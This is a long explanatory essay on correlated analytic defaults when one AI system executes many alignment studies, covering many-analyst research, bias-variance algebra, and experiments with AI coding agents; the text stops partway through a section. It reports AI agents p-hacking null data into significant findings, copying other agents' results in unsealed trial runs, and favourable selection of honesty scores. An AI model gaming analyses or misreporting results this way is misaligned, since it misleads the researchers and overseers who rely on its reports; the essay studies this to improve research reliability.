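# Correlated analytic defaults when one AI system runs many alignment studies

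## What is an analytic default, and who decides it when an AI runs the study?

Every empirical study involves decisions that its research question does not settle. A team that wants to know whether a drug lowers blood pressure still has to decide when to take the readings, which patients to leave out and which statistical test to run, and competent colleagues would decide some of these differently. Methodologists call these choices "researcher degrees of freedom" and have worried about them in some form since at least the 1980s. AI systems now run entire studies, including studies of whether other AI systems are safe. This changes the concern because one system can run many studies.

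An *analytic choice*, or fork, is a decision in a study with two or more defensible options. A *specification* is one complete path through a study's analytic choices. Both definitions follow *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), in which 150 AI agents analysed the same stock-market data. The *executor* is the person, team or AI system that carries out the study and makes its analytic choices. An *analytic default* is the option an executor takes when nobody tells it which to take.

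Three more terms apply only to AI executors. A *model* is one trained system, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A *model family* is the set of models from one developer that share much of their training. Gao and Xiao call Opus and Sonnet two families, but both come from Anthropic, and under this definition they are two models of one family. A *run* is one independent execution of a study by an AI system.

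Human defaults have sources that a colleague can ask about, such as a supervisor's habits, the preset in a software package, or familiarity with a particular method. An AI system's defaults come from its training data and later fine-tuning, and probably no one at the developer chose a rule for, say, handling outliers in trading data. The person who writes the instructions also influences the choice of method. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents estimated change over time by fitting a trend line, while 58% of the human teams in an earlier study of similar questions had averaged relative changes from one period to the next. The agents' instruction sheet asked for an average change per year and a test against no change, and Gao and Xiao suspect that this wording favoured the trend line. The choice may therefore have come partly from the model and partly from whoever drafted the sheet, and neither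 recorded a reason for it.

### An experiment on honesty

Suppose a laboratory runs an ordinary experiment on a new training method that should make a chat model more honest. In a short brief, it asks the AI running the study to train the model with the method, give 1,000 prompts to the original and trained versions, and report whether the method makes the model more honest.

The executor can use an existing measure of honesty. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model itself believes, made with the intent that the listener accept it. This separates honesty from accuracy, since a model can be sincerely wrong. The procedure first gives the model a prompt that creates a motive to lie, such as a request for a misleading press statement. It then asks about the same fact three times without pressure to find out what the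 model believes. A second language model, the judge, identifies the claim in each answer, and a program compares the claims.

Even with such a procedure in hand, the brief leaves at least ten choices open.

| Analytic choice | One defensible option | Another |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | A short request with an obvious motive to lie | A long, realistic work setting |
| Sampling temperature (how random the answers are) | 0, for near-repeatable answers | 1, for the variety that users may meet |
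| Number of seeds (random starting points of the training) | One trained model | Five models from five separate trainings |
| Model that scores the answers | The judge that the benchmark's designers used | A newer or cheaper judge |
| Refusals and evasions | Count them as "did not lie" | Count them as "was not honest" |
| Excluded cases | Drop answers in the wrong format | Keep them and count them as failures |
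| Tuning of the baseline | The original model as it stands | The original model with a carefully worked instruction to be honest |
| Statistical test | Compare the two overall percentages | Compare the models prompt by prompt |
| When to stop | After the planned 1,000 prompts | Once the estimate is precise enough |
| What counts as success | Any statistically significant gain | A gain of five points with no loss of accuracy |

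A reasonable referee could accept either option in any row. Ten choices with two options each give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 specifications, and in real studies most of these choices have more than two options.

Published work includes examples of executors making these choices. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) studies dishonesty that appears in models after fine-tuning on bad examples. The experimenters ran the MASK benchmark with GPT-5-mini as the judge instead of GPT-4o to reduce cost and improve efficiency. They also left out one result because a fine-tuned model could no longer follow the answer format a benchmark required. They disclosed both decisions, and both are defensible. But the exclusion removes a case in which the training had visibly changed the model, which another team might have counted as a finding.

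The choice of judge can also change a study's result. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, their automated pipeline agreed with the hand labels 86.4% of the time, disagreeing on roughly one in seven. If those errors are equally common for the original and the trained model, the comparison between them mostly holds. But if the new training makes the model hedge, and one judge labels hedged answers as lies while another labels them as evasions, the errors skew in one direction and a different judge would give a different result.

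Refusals make the point with the least arithmetic. Say the 1,000 prompts come out like this:

| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Honest answers | 500 | 420 |
| Lies | 300 | 180 |
| Refusals and evasions | 200 | 400 |
| Score A: share of answers that are not lies | 70% | 82% |
| Score B: share of answers that are honest | 50% | 42% |

The method works according to score A, which rises 12 points, but does harm according to score B, which falls 8. The training taught the model to dodge questions, so it lies less but also tells the truth less. A larger sample would not resolve the disagreement. With 1,000 prompts per model, both differences are already statistically significant (about 6 and 3.6 standard errors), and more prompts would only make the two opposite conclusions firmer.

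Ren and colleagues report both scores in the same paper. Their honesty score is score A, one minus the share of lies. They record evasions separately and do not count them as lies, because their framework covers false statements and not silence. They also report score B, how often models are explicitly honest, and no model in their comparison exceeds 46%. Which score a laboratory should care about depends on what it wants the model for. For example, an evasion is little help to someone who asks a coding assistant whether it deleted a file.

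A careful executor would publish the whole table, so an attentive reader could see the evasion. But an abstract has room for only one conclusion, and later work that cites "the method improves honesty" will not include the table.

### How much human teams differ

Researchers have measured this kind of disagreement in *many-analyst studies*, in which many teams test the same hypothesis on the same data without seeing each other's work. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds of a red card for darker-skinned players) to 2.93 (almost three times the odds). The teams used 21 different sets of control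 variables. Neither the analysts' expertise, nor their prior beliefs, nor peer ratings of their methods explained the spread.

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams international survey data and asked them to test a familiar hypothesis, that immigration reduces public support for social policy. Of the teams' 1,253 statistical models, about a quarter showed a significant negative effect, 16.9% showed a significant positive one, and the rest showed no effect distinguishable from zero. The organisers then catalogued the teams' decisions and found that the 107 made by at least three teams explained 2.6% of the variation in results. They concluded that researchers make decisions "so minute that they often do not even register as decisions". This is a problem for any plan to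 deal with defaults by asking executors to list them, because an executor cannot list a choice it did not notice.

The largest of the three comes from finance. In *Nonstandard Errors*, Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2024) had 164 teams test six hypotheses on 17 years of trading in a European stock-index future. They call the spread of estimates across teams the *nonstandard error* and measure it as the width of the middle half. For the yearly trend in market efficiency, the median estimate was −1.1%, and the middle half spanned 6.7 percentage points. A typical team's own standard error would imply a span of about 3.4 points. Hypotheses that left fewer decisions to the analyst, such as the trend in clients' share of trading volume, produced less spread. Testing whether a model is "more honest" surely leaves more decisions to the analyst than measuring a share of volume, as testing market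 efficiency does.

Critics have argued that such results overstate the problem. Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, reanalysed the red-card project and questioned the sweeping conclusions many readers had drawn from it. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, replied to Breznau and colleagues that their teams had tested several hypotheses, using at least two measures of immigration and six of policy support, from pensions to housing. This objection is a good one, and it also applies to the honesty experiment. Whether the model lies less and whether it tells the truth more often are different questions, and the brief specified neither. When a brief is vague, the executor has to pick the question. A more precise brief would remove this fork but leave most of the other nine.

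The human studies apply only partly to alignment research. Their organisers gave every team a finished data set, so the teams could differ only in how they analysed it, although Breznau and colleagues did let teams add outside data. The executor of an alignment experiment usually produces the data too, and must first choose the prompt wording, the temperature, the seeds and how to tune the baseline. The human studies do not measure the disagreement that such choices cause. The extra choices probably leave more room to differ, but this is a guess based on how the work is structured.

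### One executor, hundreds of studies

Suppose a hundred laboratories run honesty tests on training methods that all have the side effect of making models dodge questions. If sixty laboratories use score A and forty use score B, sixty papers will report that the methods work and forty will report that they don't, and eventually someone will trace the disagreement to how refusals were scored. If one AI system runs all hundred studies and uses score A by default, all hundred papers will report that the methods work. No one has made an error or hidden anything, but there is no disagreement to prompt anyone to check how refusals were scored.

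Menkveld and colleagues note that if all researchers agree on one path as the most reasonable, the nonstandard error is zero. This holds even if the path is a bad one. It rarely matters for human teams, because they seldom agree so completely, but copies of one AI system could do so routinely. If one system makes these small choices in hundreds of studies, the literature might lose only some variety, or it might also lose the partial canceling of different analysts' biases.

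### Defaults, mistakes and selective reporting

Mistakes and selective reporting can also distort a study's result, and both are easy to confuse with defaults. A mistake is a step that no competent referee would defend, such as a parsing bug that labels every refusal a "lie". Selective reporting means trying several options and keeping the one with the most welcome result. Its best-known form is *p-hacking*, the search for an analysis that reaches statistical significance. A default is neither of these. An executor that uses score A because it always does has taken a defensible step and has not tried the alternative.

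Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran an experiment in which all three can be seen separately. They ran nearly 5,000 AI analyses of three data sets, including the red-card data, and a separate AI auditor read the full record of each run. The auditor rejected runs with invented results, the wrong target quantity or no statement of uncertainty, and 67% passed. Even after this screen for mistakes, the remaining runs disagreed, on one data set even about the direction of the effect.

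The instructions introduced selection, because some analysts were told to look for support for the hypothesis, in the strongest version by openly p-hacking. The share of runs that declared the hypothesis supported was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under that version than under the most sceptical instruction, depending on the data set. Other runs had a neutral instruction that didn't hint at a preferred answer. A default, as used here, is any choice those runs made where the task left them free.

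The finished paper may not show whether the executor computed both scores and kept the flattering one or only ever computed score A, since either executor can write the same sentence with the same number. If score B had been the more flattering one, the first executor would have switched to it, while the second would still have reported score A.

Checking the code catches mistakes, and *preregistration*, in which researchers publish their analysis plan before seeing the data, restrains selection. Silberzahn and colleagues point out that preregistration would not have removed the spread in their 29 teams' results, because each team could have registered its own defensible plan in good faith. By the same reasoning, an AI system can preregister score A for a hundred studies, follow every plan, and still use the same default in all of them.

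It is not always clear whether an analytic choice is a default or a mistake, because that depends on what counts as defensible. Gao and Xiao had AI agents list 1,857 possible options for the analyses in ten published management-journal papers, and had other AI agents grade them. The graders called 952 valid, 281 invalid and 624, about a third, questionable. In three of the ten papers, an option graded invalid was the published authors' own main choice. Human methodologists might draw the line elsewhere than the AI graders did.

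## When do many analysts' biases cancel, and when does one bias remain?

When executors have different defaults, averaging their results can partly cancel their errors, but when one AI system runs every study, averaging does not reduce the error from its default. The algebra that shows this also gives the conditions under which the single AI system is the better choice. The case against relying on one executor therefore depends on actual numbers, some of which researchers dispute.

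### Three parts of an error

Take a study that estimates a single number, such as how many percentage points a training method adds to a model's honesty. Its error is the reported number minus the true one, and it has three parts:

error = F + E + R

The field bias F is the same in every study of the question. The executor bias E is the same in every study by one executor but differs between executors. The remainder R changes from run to run, even when the same executor repeats the whole study. E averages zero across executors by definition, because any bias common to all of them is counted in F. The *shared bias* is therefore F + E across one executor's studies, but only F across a field with many independent executors.

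Suppose a method adds 5 points in ordinary use. Every laboratory tests it on the same benchmark, whose prompts overstate the gain by 2 points. One executor always picks a judge model that overstates it by another 3. In one run, an unlucky random seed lowers the result by 1 point, so the measured gain is 5 + 2 + 3 − 1 = 9 points. If that executor runs a hundred more studies, the effects of good and bad seeds cancel and the mean settles at 10. If a hundred executors run one study each, with judges that err in different directions, the judges' errors mostly cancel too, and the mean settles near 7 rather than 5 because every study still uses the same benchmark.

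Averaging reduces the variation in R because its values differ. If they are independent and each has variance σ², the mean of n of them has variance σ²/n. Averaging n copies of a constant leaves it unchanged.

An executor can have a fixed bias without making the same choice every time. Suppose an AI system uses a lenient judge in seven runs out of ten and a strict one in the other three. The variation between runs is part of R and averages out, but the mean converges on the result of the 70:30 mixture, and E is the error of that mixture. Studies from this system would visibly disagree and could still converge on a wrong number. Gao and Xiao found that their 150 agents disagreed about as much as human teams do, but this settles little about whether the agents' biases cancel. The agents also explored a narrower set of forks than the humans, and averaging their results can't add an option that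 none of them tried.

Whether an error belongs to F or to R can also depend on how a field organises itself. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that small data sets, inconsistent methods and unreliable evaluation setups hold back research on the safety of language models, and sometimes make it impossible to compare attacks and defences fairly. The error from using only 200 test prompts is part of R if each laboratory writes its own, but part of F if they all download the same set, in which case further studies on those prompts do not reduce it. Inconsistent methods make two papers hard to compare, but they also keep E from being the same everywhere.

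### One bias, two descriptions

A fixed bias in one AI model and correlated errors across the studies it runs are two descriptions of the same problem.

If we know which AI system ran the studies, we can treat E as a constant. The runs scatter independently around it, but it is the wrong value. We have to treat E as random if we don't yet know which system will run the studies, or which way it is biased. Every study will then receive the same draw of E, so if one result is too high, the others probably are too.

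The second description leads to a formula for the error correlation. Write σ_E² for the variance of bias across executors and σ_R² for the variance from run to run. Two studies by one executor have E in common, so their covariance is σ_E², and each has a total variance of σ_E² + σ_R². Dividing one by the other gives

r = σ_E² / (σ_E² + σ_R²)

Repeated runs of one system on one question are not enough to estimate this r. Their spread gives an estimate of σ_R, but E is the same in every run and so doesn't affect the spread. Estimating r requires several executors, or many questions with known answers. Forecasting provides such questions because their answers eventually become known. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical error correlation between human forecasters, well below its figure for AI models.

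### The effective number of studies

Suppose n studies each have variance σ², and every pair has the same error correlation r. The variance of their sum contains n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean:

Var(mean) = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

A set of m independent studies would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the *effective number of studies*, the number of independent studies that would carry as much information:

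effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

As n grows, this approaches 1/r and never exceeds it.

| Error correlation r | 10 studies count as | 25 studies count as | 100 studies count as | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 25 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 7.4 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.33 |
| 0.96 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 |

At a correlation of 0.3, going from ten studies to a hundred adds the equivalent of about half an independent study. Ten studies correlated at 0.1 provide more independent evidence than any number of studies correlated at 0.3. Money for ninety more studies would be better spent on making the first ten less alike.

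The formula is simpler than a real literature, where some pairs of studies have much more in common than others, and it leaves out F. Spiro states that a crowd's errors cancel only if they are unbiased and approximately independent, and the effective number covers only independence. The mean of a hundred fully independent studies is still off by F. A measured correlation can miss this bias, because the usual coefficient compares each forecaster's errors with that forecaster's own average error. If every forecaster is 10 points too high on every question, those 10 points do not affect the coefficient.

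### A case where the AI is better at first

Low spread is valuable, and an executor with a large bias can beat one with a small bias if its results vary less. Suppose human teams have a shared bias of 0.2 and a spread (standard deviation) of 1, in whatever units the study uses. An AI system has a bias of 0.5 and a spread of 0.1. The usual measure of accuracy is the *mean squared error*, the average squared distance from the truth. For the mean of n studies it is

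mean squared error = bias² + spread²/n

For the human teams, the spread includes both E and R, since each study comes from a different team. For the AI, E is part of the bias.

| Number of studies averaged | Human teams | One AI system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 + 1 = 1.04 | 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 25 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

On this measure, the AI is four times better than the humans for a single study, but the humans are three times better for the average of 25 studies. The two errors are equal when 0.04 + 1/n = 0.25 + 0.01/n, which gives n = 0.99/0.21, or about 4.7 studies. A laboratory that can run only one study should use the AI. A field that intends to pool its results should not use the same AI for all of them, because almost all of the AI's error is bias, which averaging more of its studies does not reduce.

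The AI's 25 studies would also look far more trustworthy. Their mean has a standard error of 0.1/√25 = 0.02, so the 95% interval is about ±0.04, but its center is off by 0.5, which is 25 standard errors from the truth. The human interval is about ±0.39, and its center is off by 0.2. Intervals like the human one would contain the truth about 83% of the time, which is worse than the nominal 95% but still useful. A reader who knew only the two intervals would prefer the AI's because it is about ten times narrower.

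The same thing happens in human fields, but it takes more studies. With 400 human studies, the interval shrinks to about plus or minus 0.1, but the mean is still off by 0.2, so the interval would contain the truth only about 2% of the time.

Describing the AI's errors as correlated gives the same answer. If systems of this kind typically have a bias of size 0.5, as likely to be upward as downward, then r = 0.25/0.26 = 0.96, as in the last row of the first table, and 25 studies count as 1.04 independent studies. The variance of their mean is 0.26/1.04 = 0.25, which is also the AI's mean squared error after 25 studies.

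These numbers are invented, and changing either the AI's spread or the human teams' shared bias can change the verdict. If the AI's spread were 1, the same as the human spread, the AI would do worse from the first study (1.25 against 1.04). Gao and Xiao's result is a reason to doubt that AI analysts are always as consistent as the assumed spread of 0.1. If the human teams had no shared bias, the lines would cross at about four studies. If their shared bias were 0.5 or more, the lines would never cross and the AI would be better at every n. The case for using many human analysts therefore depends on most of their bias varying from team to team.

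### Do human analysts' biases scatter?

Analysts in the many-analyst projects disagreed a lot, but their biases cancel only if their errors fall on both sides of the truth. Nobody knows the truth on questions like the effect of immigration on welfare attitudes, so researchers can't check this directly. They have instead tested whether analysts' beliefs predict their results, because a belief shared by a whole profession could bias all its studies in the same direction.

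Breznau and colleagues surveyed their participants on attitudes to immigration, belief in the hypothesis, and experience with the methods and the topic. None of these was statistically significantly associated with the teams' estimates or conclusions. Researcher characteristics explained at most 1.2% of the variation in estimates, and 95.2% remained unexplained after the organisers also accounted for design decisions. This suggests that human analysts differ for many small reasons that have little to do with what they want to find, which is close to the condition under which their biases would cancel.

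One of the organisers later reached a different conclusion from the same data. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, grouped the 71 teams that produced estimates by whether their members wanted immigration laws relaxed or tightened. After adjusting for academic discipline, statistical skill and experience, they found that pro-immigration teams estimated a more positive effect of immigration on support for social programmes than anti-immigration teams did. The gap was 0.085 (standard error 0.031), about the distance between the 16th and 63rd percentiles of all the estimates.

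The 2022 analysis measured the effect of beliefs while holding many features of the teams' specifications constant. Borjas and Breznau object that beliefs influence results through the specification, so holding it constant removes the effect being measured. A study of whether training makes runners faster would have the same problem if it compared only runners who were equally fit.

They trace 68% of the gap to five design decisions:

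- whether to combine the survey's questions about pensions, health, jobs and so on into one index
- whether to measure immigration as the share of residents born abroad or as net arrivals
- whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for the grouping of respondents by country and year
- whether to include every available country
- whether to include the 2016 survey

No single decision had much effect, but some combinations did. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the most negative average estimates, and only pro-immigration teams used those with the most positive ones.

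If Borjas and Breznau are right, some of the bias in human research comes from researchers' views on immigration, and it cancels only if those views are balanced across the researchers. In this group, the biases nearly cancelled. The 31 pro-immigration teams had estimates averaging 0.027 above those of moderate teams, and the nine anti-immigration teams had estimates averaging 0.057 below. Across all 71 teams, the net shift is (31 × 0.027 − 9 × 0.057)/71, or about 0.005, a small fraction of the 0.085 gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams. If every team had been pro-immigration, the full 0.027 shift would have remained. Similarly, if one AI system ran every study, its bias would remain, whichever way it leaned.

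The effect itself may not exist. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the published numbers but argue that they depend on a coding error, which in effect excluded 80 data points from four teams that contradict the hypothesis. The adjustment for discipline compares teams within the same category, and these four were alone in their categories, so they had no comparison group. When Auspurg and Brüderl recoded the categories, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, reply that there was no coding error and that nothing in the comment gives them reason to change their conclusions.

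Borjas and Breznau fitted 883 specifications and found that ideology had an effect significant at the 10% level in 88.2% of them. Auspurg and Brüderl fitted 84, and according to a passage quoted in the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, ideology had no distinguishable effect in 81. Both pairs started from the same 71 teams' results but disagree about which adjustments and weights are defensible, and running more specifications doesn't help resolve that.

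In the raw data, the three groups' averages are close together (0.014 for pro-immigration teams, −0.008 for moderates and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams). The differences become large only after adjustment for discipline, and Auspurg and Brüderl are probably right that this adjustment needs a strong justification. Borjas and Breznau give a reason for it, that disciplines differ in both politics and methods, but they also call their findings exploratory and note that nine anti-immigration teams are too few for a reliable estimate. On either account, policy beliefs added little net bias, because they either added almost none or added bias in both directions that mostly offset. Neither account establishes that the centre of the 71 teams' estimates is correct.

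Using the same data, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, split the human teams into thirds by their attitude to immigration. The most anti-immigration third had a mean estimate of −0.013, against −0.001 for the middle third. They then told two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to act as a social scientist who believes that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. Both agents changed their methods, but each one's mean estimate moved only from −0.008 to −0.007. This is reassuring about bias from users, but it also suggests that a hundred researchers with different politics would get similar estimates if they all used the same agent. With 20 runs per condition and one data set, the experiment can't rule out a small shift, and the effect of a user's opinions about immigration may not predict the effect of a laboratory's hopes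 for its own safety method.

### Biases that a whole human field shares

F could also come from training, not only from political belief. More than half of the researchers in the immigration project were sociologists and another quarter were political scientists, and Borjas and Breznau note that disciplines teach their own preferred methods. Another possible source is the project's first task. To learn the data, every team reproduced a well-known paper that had found no effect, and the estimates of all three groups then clustered around zero. Borjas and Breznau would not be surprised if that task had influenced the results. If it did, all the teams' estimates share an error component, even though the project is the best-known demonstration of how much analysts differ.

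Peer review may add to this. The participants rated descriptions of each other's methods without seeing the results, and they gave the highest scores to moderate teams, which mostly stayed near the conventional analysis. Borjas and Breznau point out that the conventional analysis isn't necessarily unbiased. If reviewers reward it, executors become more alike and E shrinks, but F does not change.

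Expectations can also affect which mistakes researchers catch. In *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors’ biases*, Ferman and Finamor (2025) gave applicants for research jobs at an international economic organisation a programming task, and randomised whether a simple coding error would produce an expected or an unexpected result. Applicants were 20% more likely to detect the error when the result was unexpected. Suppose researchers in a field make 100 errors that favour their expectations and 100 that go against them. If they catch 50 of the first kind and 60 of the second, they leave 50 that favour their expectations and 40 that don't. The resulting bias is mild, but it is in the same direction in every study whose executor has the same expectation.

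Publication probably has a larger effect. Borjas and Breznau's list of known distortions includes editors and reviewers who filter findings for reasons that are not purely scientific, and researchers who never submit some of their results. Suppose a training method does nothing, and journals accept only statistically significant gains. A study is then published only if chance puts its estimate at least 1.96 standard errors above zero. The published estimates would average about 2.34 standard errors above zero, even across a thousand studies. If journals instead accepted every positive estimate, the average would still be 0.80 standard errors above zero.

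The many-analyst projects provide little evidence about how incentives bias analysts, because their organisers tried to remove the incentive to reach a particular result. Breznau and colleagues guaranteed co-authorship to every participant who finished the study, whatever they found. Results would vary less in an ordinary literature, where that incentive remains.

AI agents can apply a similar filter inside a single study. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four frontier agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". Depending on the agent, between 54% and 98% of the reports contained a statistically significant result, compared with the 5% expected from a valid test. Chance produces negative effects as often as positive ones, so if an agent reports whichever it finds, the estimates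 could average to zero even though there are too many significant results. In tests of safety methods, though, it's usually clear beforehand which direction would be welcome, and errors selected in that direction don't cancel.

Not every agent behaved this way on every task. When Gunsilius and colleagues asked for the most statistically compelling result in data from a classic minimum-wage study, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when that analysis looked favourable. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used the same specification each time. GPT-6.1-Sol's bias comes from selection, while Claude Sonnet 5.5's bias is whatever error its default specification has.

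An AI system may also share the human field's bias in addition to having its own. Spiro compared errors by topic and found that, before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters' biases correlated at 0.87 with those of the AI models. He infers that the models inherited human biases from their training data. The comparison covers only five topics and just misses the usual threshold for significance, so the evidence is only suggestive. If he is right, the AI's bias of 0.5 in the worked example would include the humans' 0.2, and averaging human and AI studies together would not remove that 0.2.

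We can only guess how large F is among human alignment researchers. It could well be larger than in the immigration project, because laboratories reuse each other's benchmarks and judge models, and a team that has spent months on a training method usually wants it to work. If the human shared bias in the worked example were 0.4 instead of 0.2, human teams would need about eleven studies, rather than five, before their average was more accurate than the AI's.

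## Do repeated runs of one AI system make the same analytic choices?

Averaging an AI system's studies removes only the part of its error that varies from run to run, so it matters how much the runs vary and on which choices. In 2026, six groups of researchers gave AI agents the same data and question dozens or hundreds of times and compared the results. Some report that agents use a narrower set of methods than human teams, while others report that agents are at least as varied. Most of this apparent conflict comes from measuring different things. An agent can try many specifications but make the most important choice the same way in all of them. Its estimates can also vary widely even if it never considers a method that most human teams would use.

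### Two models with different habits

Gao and Xiao ran 150 copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 100 using Sonnet 4.6 and 50 using Opus 4.6. Each agent received ten years of trades and price quotes (about seven billion rows) for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. The agents had to estimate the yearly trend in six properties of the market, including efficiency, trading volume and volatility. They worked in sealed containers because, in trial runs without containers, some agents had found and copied other agents' results.

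The two models tended to make different analytic choices. One of the six questions was whether the market had become more efficient. In an efficient market, past price changes don't help to predict the next one, and finance researchers commonly check this in two ways. *Autocorrelation* measures how closely each price change is related to the one before it. A *variance ratio* compares changes over long and short intervals. If price changes are unpredictable, five-minute changes should have five times the variance of one-minute changes. All 50 Opus agents used variance ratios, while 87% of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation. On three of the questions, 64% to 88% of Opus agents analysed logarithms, compared with 4% to 31% of Sonnet agents. The two models' estimates had significantly different distributions on all six questions.

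Much of the disagreement among the 150 agents is therefore disagreement between two models, and its size depends on how many copies of each the experimenters ran. They ran 100 Sonnet agents and 50 Opus agents, and 58% of the group used autocorrelation; with the numbers reversed, about 29% would have. A laboratory that ran only Opus would have seen no disagreement about how to measure efficiency.

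Runs of the same model did disagree on other choices. One was whether to analyse autocorrelation, which can be negative, as a signed number or as an absolute value. If it moves from −0.05 to −0.02, the signed value rises but the absolute value falls. The median estimate was +1.6% a year among agents that used absolute values and −0.6% among those that used signed values. No Opus agent used autocorrelation, so this disagreement was entirely between Sonnet agents.

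On one choice, all 150 agents agreed, regardless of model. They fitted a trend line, whereas 58% of the human teams averaged relative changes. The agents might still average relative changes occasionally. If they did so in 1% of runs, there would be about a 22% chance of seeing no case in 150 runs. At 2%, that chance falls to about 5%, so the true rate is probably below 2%.

### A default that looks like a consensus

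Trading volume is the clearest example of how a shared default can be mistaken for agreement. An analyst can count the shares that changed hands or the dollars that buyers paid for them. In these data, share volume fell by about 4.6% a year while dollar volume rose by about 6.1% a year, because the price of a share in the fund went up. Both measures are valid, since dollar volume shows how much money flowed through the market and share volume removes the effect of rising prices.

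Only 60 of the 150 Claude agents counted shares, and most of the rest counted dollars. All 150 estimates were statistically significant. Anyone who read all the reports would notice two confident, opposite answers and soon find out why. Agents that made the same choice got nearly the same estimate, with the middle half of their estimates spanning at most 0.25 percentage points.

Gao and Xiao then gave the same task to 35 agents running Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on two of OpenAI's models. This time 34 of the 35 counted shares. The middle half of the estimates spanned 1.7 percentage points, down from 10.7.

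Both groups of agents had the same data and question, but the drop makes the Codex agents look far more reliable. Among the Claude agents, 40% counted shares, so the lower quartile of the estimates was near −4.6 and the upper quartile was near +6.1, a distance of 10.7. Among the Codex agents, 97% counted shares, so both quartiles fell within that group and the distance between them no longer included the gap between the two measures. The distance would have shrunk in much the same way if only 80% of the Codex agents had counted shares, because it excludes the outer quarter of estimates at each end.

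If these 35 analyses were the published literature, 34 papers would report that trading volume had fallen and one would report a rise of 5.8% a year. A reviewer would probably suspect an error in that paper, although its estimate is close to what most of the Claude agents found.

Agents can agree without sharing a default. For the quoted spread, the gap between the best advertised buying and selling prices, the Claude and Codex agents both had a median estimate of −6.2% a year. For volatility, the medians were +3.1% and +2.9%. These questions leave less doubt about what to measure, so the agreement probably reflects the data. But a reader who saw only the estimates could not distinguish this agreement from the Codex agents' agreement on volume. The reader would also need to know that another measure existed and what result it gave.

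### The same task that human teams had

The comparison between these agents and human teams is weakened by the humans having had a different data set and different instructions. Gao and Xiao note that their own instruction sheet may have favoured a trend line. Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI "Errors"*, avoid much of this problem by giving GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, the six hypotheses from the original study of 164 human teams, along with the instruction sheet, website text and coordinators' emails those teams had received.

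GPT-5.2 still mostly fitted a linear trend, while the human teams were more evenly split between linear trends, average relative changes and average differences in logarithms. Both groups read the same instructions, so the wording can't fully explain this difference, although a language model might follow a hint in the wording more closely than people do. The AI runs were also more alike in other ways. They almost never used daily data, although many human teams did. They rarely removed the opening and closing periods of the trading day, left out the weeks when futures contracts settle, or adjusted for outliers. A substantial share of the human teams took each of these steps.

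The AI estimates varied less than the human ones and, on the more complex hypotheses, were centred on different values. The differences remained when Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison using only the highest-quality human results. In later conference slides, Yu (2026) reports that the AI and human distributions differed significantly on all six hypotheses, including the simple ones. A question such as whether clients' share of trading volume has changed involves few analytic choices, so a single default in the model can determine most of the result.

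This pattern, a small spread around a centre that may be wrong, makes averaging ineffective. But a difference from human teams is not necessarily a bias. In a blog post, Menkveld (2026) compares 158 AI estimates with the 164 human ones and notes that some human estimates of yearly change were below −100,000%, while no AI estimate was close to this. Averaging relative changes can produce such numbers because each change is divided by the previous period's value, which may be close to zero. If a measure goes from 0.01 to −10, its relative change is −100,100%. The AI runs avoided this fault by not using this method. Donovan (2026), who discussed the paper at the conference, suggested that researchers should first settle on a true answer for these hypotheses. Without one, we know that the AI and human results have different centres, but not which is closer to the truth.

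The experiment may also make the model's habits look narrower than they are. The trading data were confidential, so GPT-5.2 never saw them. It wrote code from a description, the researchers ran the code on their own computers, and the model received only error messages. A human analyst who plots the data will see an outlier and may decide to remove it. GPT-5.2 couldn't look at the data, which could explain some of the cleaning steps it left out. The lack of access is less likely to explain the trend line, because Gao and Xiao's agents had full access to their data and made the same choice.

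Huang and colleagues also tested three earlier OpenAI models (o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1) and found similar choices. Defaults can therefore persist across several releases from one developer. If this is typical, a laboratory that repeats an old study with the newest model from the same company may get the same result because the two models share analytic defaults.

### Runs that vary as much as human teams

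Alizadeh and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion using the immigration data from Breznau and colleagues' study. They ran Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, 20 times each, and compared the runs with 20 randomly chosen teams from the 73 human teams. Each run designed its own test of the hypothesis, wrote the code, and drew a conclusion.

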